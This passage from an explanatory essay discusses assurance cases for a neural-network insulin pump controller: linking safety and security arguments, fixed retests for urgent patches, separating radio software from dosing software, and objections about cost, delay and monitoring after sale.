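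The manufacturer could instead keep two separate cases and connect them through explicit assumptions. The safety case assumes, for instance, that only the manufacturer can change the guard, and the security case has to support that assumption. Different specialists can then maintain each case, which is useful because security evidence goes out of date much faster. Carmakers are already close to this arrangement. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports that they have used safety cases for the safety standard ISO 26262 and that a newer standard, ISO 21434, requires security arguments. The weakness is that both teams can miss a problem that involves safety and security together. For example, a pump that locks after five failed pairing attempts may look good in the security case while the safety team never hears about the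 lock.

Another option is to limit the harm from a successful attack, so that its probability matters less. A separate chip that no update can alter could cap the pump's delivery at two units an hour. Even an attacker who controlled the network, the phone and the update server could not exceed that rate. But the cap would have the drawbacks of any fixed dose limit that ignores glucose, and nobody could patch a flaw in the chip.

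The most workable arrangement is probably two connected cases, with a joint review of every safety claim and a hard limit where one is practical. The manufacturer would then state that its failure rate is less than one dangerous dose in 10 million hours if a short list of security assumptions holds. Each assumption needs a named person to monitor it and a planned response if it fails. For the forged readings, the response might be to stop automatic dosing above the background rate until a patch arrives.

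### Urgent patches without a full retest

A fix for the pump's Bluetooth software should not have to wait for engineers to repeat every test of the network. AMLAS supports a shorter route, because Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage for every update but do not require the earlier stages if nothing in them has changed. The file can define classes of update in advance:

| Update | Evidence that normally stays valid | Work to repeat |
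|---|---|---|
| Radio or encryption patch, dosing software identical | Everything about the network and guard | Fixed retest set and security tests of the changed part |
| New operating system or compiler, same weights | Training data and clinical trial, if doses barely change | Timing, rounding, separation and closed-loop simulation |
| New weights within an authorised PCCP | Proofs about the guard and tests of the radio | Proofs, simulations and patient tests of the network, plus attacks with false readings |
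| New guard or new group of patients | Depends on the change | New assessment of every affected claim |

The shorter route works only if the manufacturer has shown that the radio software cannot affect dosing. This takes several kinds of evidence:

- **Memory.** The processor's hardware blocks the radio software from writing to the weights, the guard or their working memory.
- **Time.** The dose calculation finishes on schedule even if the radio software crashes or tries to use the processor constantly.
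- **Data.** Messages pass through one defined interface, and the dosing software checks each of them as if an attacker had sent it.
- **Shared parts.** A fault in the radio software cannot drain the battery, stop the clock or block the glucose sensor without the pump detecting it and responding safely.

The manufacturer should test the separation by deliberately making the radio software misbehave, since a test with working software shows only that the parts work together. The separation also depends on the operating system and the bootloader, so a patch for an urgent flaw in either one doesn't qualify. In the example pump, the sensor's readings also arrive by radio, so a Bluetooth patch always needs some tests of the sensor connection.

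The fixed set of retests might take two days. Engineers first compare hashes to confirm that the dosing program, guard and weights are identical to the certified ones. They then replay 10,000 stored glucose histories, measure the slowest dose calculation under heavy radio traffic, and check pairing, alarms, meal requests and recovery from a failed update. Compared with a 30-day retest, this would get each patch to 10,000 pumps 28 days sooner, avoiding 280,000 device-days of exposure.

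The manufacturer has to agree on the set of tests with the assessor before any emergency, because engineers under pressure will be tempted to drop the slow ones. The manufacturer should also add a test whenever a patch causes a problem that the existing tests missed.

### Objections to the file

**Assurance cases can rationalise a decision already made.** A manufacturer that wants to sell its pump writes the argument that the pump is safe, and may not look hard for reasons to doubt it. This happened with a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

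The usual remedy is to have an independent reviewer try to refute each claim and to keep the unresolved doubts in the file. The assurance case by Bagheri and colleagues lists violated properties and missing data, which shows that a case can record failures, but they were not trying to sell a product. Nobody seems to have shown that products with assurance cases are safer than similar products without them. The argument should therefore never replace tests that the assessor can check directly.

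Few people understand insulin, neural networks and embedded security well enough to judge the whole file. But some of the work is mechanical, such as comparing hashes, rerunning a verifier or replaying stored histories, and a diabetes specialist can judge whether 20 to 80 mg/dL per unit is a wide enough range without knowing how the network works. For generative AI, the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could run some of the tests, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Even with this help, someone still has to notice what is missing from the file, and that takes experience that hardly anyone has with learned controllers.

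**Certification costs small firms more per device.** AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an automatic braking system for cars. If a file cost $2 million (an invented figure), that would be $200 per pump for a company that sells 10,000 and $4 for one that sells 500,000. Small firms can follow the structure of published examples such as the braking case, and a supplier could sell the same certified guard, with its evidence, to several manufacturers. Small firms would still be at a disadvantage, but their pumps can kill a wearer as easily as a large firm's, which is a reason to require the same evidence from them.

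**Delay harms patients.** Suppose a new network would prevent 20 of the 60 serious episodes of low glucose expected each year, and the review takes six months. Patients would then have about 10 episodes during the review that the network would have prevented. Suppose also that one network in 20 has a serious flaw that only the review would catch. The review then prevents more episodes than the delay allows only if such a flaw would cause more than 10 × 20 = 200 episodes before the manufacturer withdrew the network. With the monthly threshold described earlier, the manufacturer would probably notice a gradual problem long before it caused 200 episodes.

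This is a strong argument for a shorter review when harm would appear gradually and the monitoring is good. It doesn't apply to a fault that affects every pump on the same night, such as mishandling the change to winter time, because 200 people could be harmed before anyone looked at the figures. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on faults that all pumps share and on attacks through the update server.

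**Approval before sale cannot foresee use.** The FDA accepts much of this objection. In draft guidance, it acknowledges that development and testing before sale may not completely control the risks of AI devices, because the conditions of use change. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure such devices' performance in use, so the methods are evidently not settled.

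The operating domain, monitoring plan and withdrawal conditions are the best available answer to the limits of testing before sale, because they make approval depend on what happens later. But the manufacturer of an insulin pump can monitor only what the pump records. If wearers who fast for religious reasons have more episodes of low glucose, the records will show the episodes but not the fasting, and the average rate across 10,000 wearers may barely change. The manufacturer would have to interview some of the people who had episodes to find out what they have in common.
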